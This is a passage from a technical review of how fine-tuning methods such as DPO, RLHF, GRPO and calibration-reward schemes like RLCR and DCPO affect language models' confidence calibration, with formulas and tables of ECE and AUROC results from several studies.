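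AI companies have not kept this evidence up to date. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, but its loss can push confidence past it. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

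$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The quantity $m$ is $\beta$ times the rise in the log-odds of the preferred answer. If many raters judge the same pair and 73% of them prefer "C", the average loss is lowest at $m = 1$, which gives the same 92% as before. But if the data contain only one judgment of each pair, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, from 0.313 at $m = 1$ to 0.018 at $m = 4$. The limit at 92% is gone. Extra passes over the same pairs could therefore raise confidence in much the same way as extra epochs of supervised fine-tuning.

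Xiao and colleagues measured ECE on multiple-choice questions for three DPO models. They fitted one temperature for each model on a mixture of three question sets, then tested it on new questions from that mixture and on a separate set of science questions:

| Model | ECE on the mixture, before and after | ECE on science questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
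| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

The temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error on the mixture, but only 12% to 44% on the science questions. Kadavath and colleagues saw a much more complete repair. The remaining error suggests that these models' log-odds were not simply too large by a constant factor, though earlier fine-tuning may account for some of it. Xiao and colleagues did not measure AUROC.

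Xie and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-4B further training with DPO. They report in their abstract that DPO made confidence less reliable. On average across seven tasks, AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785, but ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117 as accuracy rose. The fall in average AUROC came almost entirely from one set of school mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Without that set, the average was unchanged at 0.81. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was already above 92%, so the change in AUROC depends on relatively few errors, and a change in which problems the model got wrong could explain some of it.

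This is weak evidence about training on human preferences. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a first round of preference training does to a base model. It shows only what further DPO did to one model on the seven benchmark tasks, which also supplied the training data.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

RLHF can also change how much confidence a model expresses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. When they compared two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently rated the copy with high stated confidence (7 to 10) above the one with low stated confidence (0 to 3), whether the response was good or bad.

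A preference like this can destroy information even if it is equally strong for every answer. Suppose a model can only state "high" or "low" confidence, and it says "high" for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.70. If training then adds a reward of 1 for saying "high", with $\beta = 0.5$, the model at the optimum says "high" for 97% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.57. The probability of saying "high" may still separate right answers from wrong ones, but a user who sees only the chosen word loses most of the information about which answers are right.

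Leng and colleagues found changes in this direction. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary PPO and tested stated confidence on six question sets. Compared with the fine-tuned models, PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened both ECE and AUROC. They did not separate questions whose grade had changed, so the composition effect may explain part of the fall in AUROC.

The PPO prompts in that comparison did not ask for confidence scores, so the bias toward high scores can't have directly affected that training. A second comparison is better evidence that the reward model matters. Some prompts in both of its runs asked for confidence scores. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used one that Leng and colleagues had trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The corrected reward model led to better calibration. On school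 mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's ECE was 6.4 points lower than with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score $\hat r$ for the answer without the confidence statement:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. Training with this reward also improved calibration, but because the reward is linear in $s$, the best strategy is to state 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below, rather than an intermediate value such as 60%. The formula also uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so errors in that score become errors in the training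 signal.

### Why tuned models trust their own answers

Chat models may also be overconfident because of how they handle their own text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence.

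The ratings are not consistent with one another either. Only one of the four options on each question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's message, but up to 60% when they appeared as its own reply. The effect could therefore harm ranking too, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure AUROC. They recommend putting the answer in the user's message before asking for confidence, which requires no further training.

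They explain this by proposing that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. An online essay, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, suggests why training might produce this habit. During pretraining, someone else wrote the text before each token, and that text often contains facts the model hasn't learned. A model that treats those facts as true will usually predict the rest of the text better. But when the model writes its own answer, anything it makes up carries no new information about the world.

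Instruction tuning then teaches the model to write like an expert, and experts' claims are the ones it has most reason to treat as true. According to the essay, the model therefore treats claims it made up as if they came from a reliable source. Teaching it to express doubt is harder than teaching it to sound like an expert, because whoever writes the training examples must know both the right answer and whether the model has learned it.

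The argument is consistent with the own-answer effect, but the essay reports no experiments. The argument also explains only the confidence a model expresses after it has begun to answer. In the GPT-4 plots, confidence was the probability of the answer letter, measured before the model had written any text it could mistake for evidence. That overconfidence needs another explanation, such as the sharpening expected from the RLHF objective. The tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also do not show which stage creates the own-answer effect, because they used finished chat models and had no checkpoints between supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

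Later training can weaken the habit. A reply to the essay cites a published sample of reasoning from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model begins to state a fact it has not yet worked out, then stops and derives it instead of making something up.

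## Training on right-or-wrong rewards, with and without a reward for calibration

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the model of human preferences with a check on the final answer. This check rewards neither confident wording nor expressions of doubt. In published runs, calibration got worse mainly on kinds of questions that the model hadn't trained on, and ranking didn't consistently get worse. Adding a reward for accurate stated confidence improves both calibration and ranking, though the reported loss of accuracy varies between studies.

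### How GRPO learns from right-or-wrong scores

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. If two of eight answers are right, $m$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

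Training then raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the model gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20% in one round. It then writes new answers and the process repeats. Because the advantage applies to every token, GRPO also reinforces any false statement on the way to a right answer, so a model could come to memorize falsehoods that it wrote itself.

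This reward doesn't depend on confidence. In the example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 whether the model calls it certain or doubtful, and so does "I don't know". The model therefore loses nothing by guessing instead of admitting it doesn't know, as on many benchmarks. The most confident errors can go uncorrected, because if all eight answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens in 66% of groups when the model has a 5% chance of getting the question right.

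A model should become certain of the answer to a training question, since the same answer is right every time, but that certainty is a problem when it carries over to new questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that without a term to preserve variety, the best possible model gives all its probability to a single correct response. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same reward. The reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty about the answer, but not toward one way of reaching it.

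### Confidence over the course of training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The model's average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in every answer.

They measured overconfidence with positive calibration error, which is expected calibration error (ECE) restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. With token probability as the measure of confidence, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five mathematics benchmarks. The paper's text gives these figures for AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but its results table lists 0.431 and 0.505 for that set. Over the same run, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

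Under the paper's formula, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, but the reported values do. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident bins. If so, a smaller share of answers was overconfident after training, but those answers were overconfident by a wider margin. The same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

Ranking got worse on these benchmarks, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probability and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. The composition effect may explain some of the drop, since accuracy rose by 11 points and the researchers did not separate questions whose grade had changed. When they trained the same model on programming problems instead, AUROC rose on all three test sets.

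Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps and found that the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.631 to 0.723. Both papers weight a set of 30 problems and a set of 500 equally in the average, so a few answers can make a large difference.

Three other studies compared models before and after RLVR. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on 16 benchmarks. Xie and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B on seven tasks.

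| Study | Confidence score | Test questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Token probability | Like those in training | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | Stated | Like those in training | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Ni and colleagues | Stated | Like those in training | 0.508 → 0.339 | 0.631 → 0.723 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Stated | Like those in training | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
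| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Stated | Like those in training | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Stated | Like those in training | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Xie and colleagues | Token probability | Like those in training | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |
| Ni and colleagues | Stated | Other kinds | 0.638 → 0.612 | 0.580 → 0.612 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Stated | Other kinds | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |
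| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Stated | Other kinds | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Stated | Other kinds | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

On questions like those in training, ECE fell in every row, but mostly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, average stated confidence fell only from 98.3% to 97.4%, while accuracy rose from 47.3% to 60.2%. On other kinds of questions, where accuracy improved much less or not at all, ECE rose in three of the four rows.

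AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others, usually by only a few points. Before RLVR, several models' stated confidence was already close to chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so their AUROC had little room to fall.

The probability a model assigns to its answer tokens can still signal errors when its stated confidence doesn't. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR on HotpotQA. Afterward, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but its answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics, the AUROC for answer-token probability was only 0.52. Damani and colleagues explain that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them.

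### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

Xie and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-4B with 1,600 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the data they used for GRPO. This raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. They say in their abstract that GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but neither average got worse under GRPO. Because Qwen3-4B had already been trained with GRPO, the comparison shows only that more GRPO did not fix its confidence.

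The difference is clearest when the model judged its own answer, with its probability of "Yes" as the confidence score. The training data included such judgments. As in the earlier choice between "C" and "D", cross-entropy favors a probability that matches the chance of being right, while a right-or-wrong reward favors certainty in whichever verdict is more likely.

The results on trivia questions fit this. After GRPO, the model's confidence was about zero in the four lowest-confidence bins, which held 40% of its answers, but its accuracy in those bins ranged from 14% to 30%. After supervised training, confidence in the four lowest bins ranged from 12% to 31%, and accuracy from 5% to 23%. GRPO therefore left the model underconfident at the bottom of the scale as well as overconfident at the top.

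### Overconfidence from the normalization step

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can avoid producing overconfidence by rewarding models for accurate probabilities. They had Qwen3-4B estimate the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

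ECE was 0.292 with ordinary GRPO, 0.036 when GRPO didn't divide by $\sigma$, and 0.038 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which doesn't divide by $\sigma$ either.

Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the extra penalty for a confident miss, which can make training favor an overconfident prediction. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The division turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, however far apart they are. The 90% prediction has the better score whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and training favors it. Without the division, and with the Brier score as the penalty, its advantage is +0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. The average is −0.02, so training favors the accurate 70% prediction.

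Ordinary GRPO did damage ranking in this case, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72 for the other methods. The composition effect can't explain the difference, because every model predicted the same outcomes. A simulation with 20 categories of question shows how this happens. GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, so a category with a true rate of 55% got the same score as one with a rate of 95%. As a result, AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.82, although accuracy at a cut-off of 50% was unchanged.

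The problem also grew with training. In the gene experiment, the reward on validation questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, while the other methods did best near the end of their 16 epochs. Clipping made no difference in the simulation, even with a threshold of 0.001, so PPO's clipped updates don't lead to overconfidence by themselves, and the reward matters too.

### A reward for honest confidence

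Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $c$ after its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong score $z$:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[\,p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\,\bigr] = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

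The last form shows both incentives. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $c = p$, which makes the expected reward $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at a stated confidence of 90% and 0.01 at 10%.

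The Brier score alone would not work as a reward, because the model could earn the maximum by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0%. Adding the logarithmic score to $z$ instead has a similar flaw. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0 for an answer sure to be wrong but −0.19 for one with an even chance. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled reward can combine correctness with any bounded proper scoring rule, but the logarithmic score has no bound.

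The weight on the Brier score also matters. With a weight $\lambda$ and honest confidence, the expected reward is $p - \lambda p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ all the way from 0 to 1 only if $\lambda$ is at most 1. RLCR uses a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, a deliberately wrong answer would again earn more than any answer with less than an even chance of being correct.

RLCR rewards good ranking too, but only slightly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. If it states 70% confidence every time, it gets an average reward of 0.49. If it states the correct chance for each question, it gets 0.53. Most of the available reward comes from answering correctly and getting the average confidence right.

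### What RLCR gains and costs

Four studies compare RLCR with plain RLVR using stated confidence. Each cell gives the result for plain RLVR, then for RLCR:

| Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 | 0.532 → 0.753 |
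| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 | 0.732 → 0.824 |
| Ni and colleagues, mathematics | 60.2% → 53.9% | 0.339 → 0.105 | 0.723 → 0.857 |

Calibration and ranking improved every time. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of six. Ni and colleagues report a larger loss of 9.9 points because they compare RLCR with a GRPO model that did not have to state its confidence. That model scored 63.8%, so asking for a confidence statement accounts for more than a third of the reported loss. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on the two hardest sets (32.8% compared with 40.0% on AIME24) but more accurate on the three easier ones.

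RLCR also makes answers longer, because the model analyzes its uncertainty in writing before giving a numerical confidence. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for plain RLVR. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the plain RLVR model to write the analysis barely improved its ECE, which was 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

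The improvement carries over only partly to other kinds of questions. For the model trained on HotpotQA, ECE on six other question sets was 0.21, which is still high, compared with 0.46 for plain RLVR. The model could also be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question. For mathematics, the researchers tried brief supervised training on examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. This lowered ECE further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

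### Separating the reward for confidence from the reward for accuracy

RLCR sometimes loses accuracy, even though in theory rewarding honest confidence doesn't require it. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the path of training instead of its end point. In an overconfident model, right answers still tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. A training step that makes right answers more likely therefore tends to raise average confidence, and a step that lowers average confidence tends to make right answers less likely. They prove that under these conditions the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions. The proof treats each response's confidence as fixed, however, so it doesn't apply if the model can keep an answer and change only the confidence it states.

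Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), uses this loophole. It computes one advantage from correctness, which it applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and another from the stated confidence, which it applies only to the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the share of right answers in the group and the answer's own score of 0 or 1. If 60% of the answers in the group are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one.

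On the five mathematics sets, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that the separation helps within this method.

The theory behind the confidence reward is weaker. The paper proves that the best confidence matches the model's accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO penalizes the absolute distance from the target, which is not strictly proper. In the 60% example, a model that couldn't tell which answers were right would do best by stating 80%, the median target. This did not seem to hurt in practice. A version that used only the group's accuracy as the target avoids the problem, but its ECE was 0.209.

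Later experiments don't show a clear advantage for DCPO over RLCR. Ni and colleagues found that DCPO kept more accuracy (58.8% compared with 53.9%) but had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two methods, with DCPO better on ECE and worse on AUROC. The harm from sharing one gradient may therefore depend on the training settings.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, separated rating from answering more strictly. They generated answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained a LoRA adapter only to rate them. The developer can switch the adapter on after the model has answered, so it can't affect accuracy. To set the adapter's training target, the researchers measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning and converted that spread into a probability of error, using a logistic curve fitted on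 held-out questions.

On trivia questions, this target gave an ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a Brier reward. On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, ECE was 0.032 with this target and 0.333 with the Brier reward. AUROC was nearly the same for both rewards, so the benefit was almost entirely in calibration.

But the comparison may be unfair to the Brier reward. The ratings in each group were for the same fixed answer, and GRPO normalized their rewards. Bereket and Leskovec found a bias toward overconfidence under these conditions. A run without the division by $\sigma$ would show how much of the gap comes from the target.

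Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found that changing the weight on the Brier score only traded accuracy against calibration. They therefore reward a difference in confidence instead of a match with accuracy. They cut the model's reasoning at several points, force it to answer several times from each, and train a probe to predict how often those answers are right. The extra reward is

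$$R_{\mathrm{margin}} = \bar C_{+} - \bar C_{-}$$

where $\bar C_{+}$ is the probe's average confidence at points from which at least half the answers are right, and $\bar C_{-}$ is its average at the others.

With probes on both models, the margin reward gave an average ECE of 0.091 on mathematics, compared with 0.130 for GRPO, at almost the same accuracy. The paper also reports 0.189 for RLCR, but that figure comes from stated confidence, not a probe, so it is little evidence of which reward is better. GRPO doesn't always lead to overconfidence. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the probe's ECE rose from 0.132 before GRPO to 0.203 after, entirely because the probe was underconfident.

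### Confidence levels that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues asked three models for their confidence in ten answers to each training problem. Many answers were wrong, but fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, so RLCR has few low confidences to reward.

They show how strongly this slows learning. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an expected reward of $u_i$, the gradient on its logit is

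$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the values. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model says 95% on 99 runs out of 100 and 50% on the other. The gradient toward 50% is about 0.002. If it said each half the time, the gradient would be 0.051, about 25 times as large. With groups of eight, only about 8% of groups would contain a single 50% to learn from.

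When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over their eight mathematics benchmarks, however, AUROC was 0.824 with RLCR and 0.719 for the original model. RLCR can therefore improve ranking on new problems even if AUROC doesn't rise during training.

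Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets the same kind of confidence target as in DCPO. But cross-entropy trains the model to produce 0.8 and 0.3 as often as each appears as a target, so its average confidence in the 60% example is 60%.

About 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers drew an equal number of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

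Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried:

| Method and test questions | ECE without and with CalibSFT | AUROC without and with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, mathematics | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 |
| RLCR, other subjects | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| DCPO, mathematics | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 |
| DCPO, other subjects | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |

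Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on other subjects. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less dependable. It lowered ECE everywhere, but AUROC on other subjects fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

### Companion models

Ni and colleagues leave the language model's training unchanged and train a separate network to predict its errors. During RLVR, the model produces thousands of answers, which a program grades. Their method, CoCal, saves the final layer's activations for each answer and trains a small four-layer network to predict the grade from them, going through the answers in the order the model wrote them. The network is in effect a probe trained on answers from the whole RLVR run, including early mistakes that the model no longer makes.

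On the five mathematics sets, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 while keeping GRPO's full accuracy of 63.8%. The same kind of network trained only on new answers from the finished model did slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. It also needed 14 hours of extra sampling on one processor, whereas CoCal reuses answers that already exist. The network takes about 15 seconds to train.

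Agreement among ten sampled answers ranked them about as well (AUROC 0.904), but had a higher ECE and took almost nine times as long per question. CoCal's AUROC fell to 0.726 on factual questions, which it had not trained on, but was still above RLCR's 0.666.

In the CoCal experiments, the information inside the model that separates right answers from wrong ones stayed readable in much the same form over 120 steps of RLVR. Ni and colleagues trained companions on answers from different portions of the run and tested them on checkpoints from earlier and later stages. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 in all six combinations. In the pretraining experiments on Olmo 3, by contrast, an adapter trained on the final checkpoint worked poorly on an early one.

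A user can't see this information without the companion, which needs access to the model's activations and doesn't change the model's stated confidence.

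## Finding out whether memorization is the cause

The problem researchers report most often in supervised fine-tuning is that a model's confidence keeps rising after its accuracy levels off. Memorization is the usual explanation, and it fits most experiments in which a model sees the same examples many times. But few of those experiments rule out overall logit growth or a change in how the model words its answers as the cause. In reinforcement learning, a recent experiment shows more directly that models memorize false statements they wrote themselves.

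### What the memorization account predicts

According to the memorization account, language models become overconfident in the same way image classifiers do. A model that has fitted its training examples gives their answers near-certain probability, and it stays that confident on new questions even though it is less accurate on them. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every answer, and is right on 99% of the training questions but only 75% of new ones. It is calibrated on the training questions and overconfident by 24 points on the new ones. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss is computed only on the training questions.

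If memorization causes overconfidence, the overconfidence should appear once the model has fitted its training examples and get worse with more passes, a higher learning rate or more trainable weights. Training for the same number of steps on new examples should do little harm. The explanation would be doubtful if training on new examples increased overconfidence as fast as training on repeated ones, or if stronger memorization left calibration unchanged.

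Two other explanations predict some of the same results as memorization. Further training can enlarge all the logits by a similar factor, which raises confidence whether or not a question resembles a training example. Fine-tuning also teaches the model a format and a narrower choice of words. That changes token probabilities even if the model has as much information about its errors as before.

### Rising perplexity at steady accuracy

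Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 worked mathematics problems for ten epochs. They compared the checkpoints after epochs 3 and 10:

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on school mathematics problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on the same problems with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
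| Average accuracy on six other question sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| AUROC for telling training examples from unseen ones by their loss | 0.585 | 0.722 |

The last row measures memorization, not the error signal. By epoch 10, it was much easier to tell from the loss whether the model had trained on an example. The model's perplexity on the reference solutions to the test problems was about 4.5 times as high as at epoch 3. Ruan and colleagues use the term "over-memorization" for this combination of high test perplexity and good test accuracy.

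Perplexity on a reference solution also rises when the model comes to prefer another valid solution, so high perplexity doesn't show that the model is wrong about the final answer, or even overconfident in it.

The rise in ECE is better evidence of damage, but Ruan and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability over the whole solution, which also depends on how strongly the model favors a particular wording. They did not report how well this score ranked right answers above wrong ones, so the result shows that calibration drifted but not that ranking got worse.

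Other runs fit the account's predictions about what speeds up the damage. A learning rate ten times lower delayed the rise in perplexity, but 20 epochs at that rate had much the same effect as training at the higher rate. Full fine-tuning raised perplexity more than LoRA did, as did applying LoRA to more of the weight matrices. The pattern also appeared in code generation and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where perplexity rose from 4.5 after epoch 2 to 40.5 after epoch 10. Steady accuracy on GPQA means little, however, because the model never scored above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

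### Verbatim memorization before the usual stopping point

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs, on at most 5,000 examples at a time. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before validation perplexity or the task score had reached its best value. Without countermeasures, Pythia 2.8B memorized 12% of passages and Llama 3 70B memorized 26%.

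These experiments did not measure calibration, but if perplexity on unseen text is still improving while a model memorizes, memorization alone isn't enough to make its probabilities worse overall. A model can also recall a passage verbatim without being nearly certain of each token. In this test the model always picked the most likely token, so it could reproduce a passage whose tokens each had a probability of only 40%, as long as no alternative was more likely. Passages could therefore pass the test well before the model became overconfident.

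*Memory Dial* (2026) is more direct counterevidence. Its training method has a setting that increases the pressure to memorize, and as that pressure rose, ECE on a set of school science questions improved slightly. A result on one question set can't refute the account, but it shows that more memorization doesn't always make calibration worse.

### Overconfidence from data the model already knows

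Some training examples may do more harm than others. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model could answer them before fine-tuning. They used ten prompts per question, each with four different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. A question counted as known if the most likely answer was right under all ten prompts, and as new if none of the 170 answers was right. They left out the other questions.

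They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of the same size, from all new to all known questions. ECE rose with the share of known questions, and even a mixture with one-fifth known questions led to higher ECE than one with none. When the model trained only on known questions, test accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85% on both right and wrong answers. When the model trained only on new questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. At step 600, AUROC was 0.77 after training on known questions and 0.85 after training on new ones. The composition effect may explain part of that gap, since the two models probably made different errors. The ECE pattern also appeared in three other models and with full fine-tuning.

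Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that a model's prior knowledge leads to overconfidence. Their way of sorting the questions could produce the same result without any memorization. If a training set contains only questions the model gets right, loss is lowest at 100% confidence. For example, a model might be 80% confident on two-option questions and get 80% of them right. On the questions it gets right, raising its confidence to 99% would cut its loss from 0.223 to 0.010. On the full set, the same change would raise its loss from 0.500 to 0.929.

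Training on the new questions has the opposite effect, because it penalizes misplaced confidence. A model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 170 tries, so a multiple-choice question counts as new only if the model firmly prefers a wrong option.

This also suggests how repetition might cause overconfidence on an ordinary, unsorted dataset. After a few passes, the model gets almost every training example right, including those that were new at first. Later passes then resemble training only on known data, because the model makes hardly any errors that would lower its confidence. If so, known data and repeated data cause overconfidence in the same way, and a single pass over a random sample should be safe.

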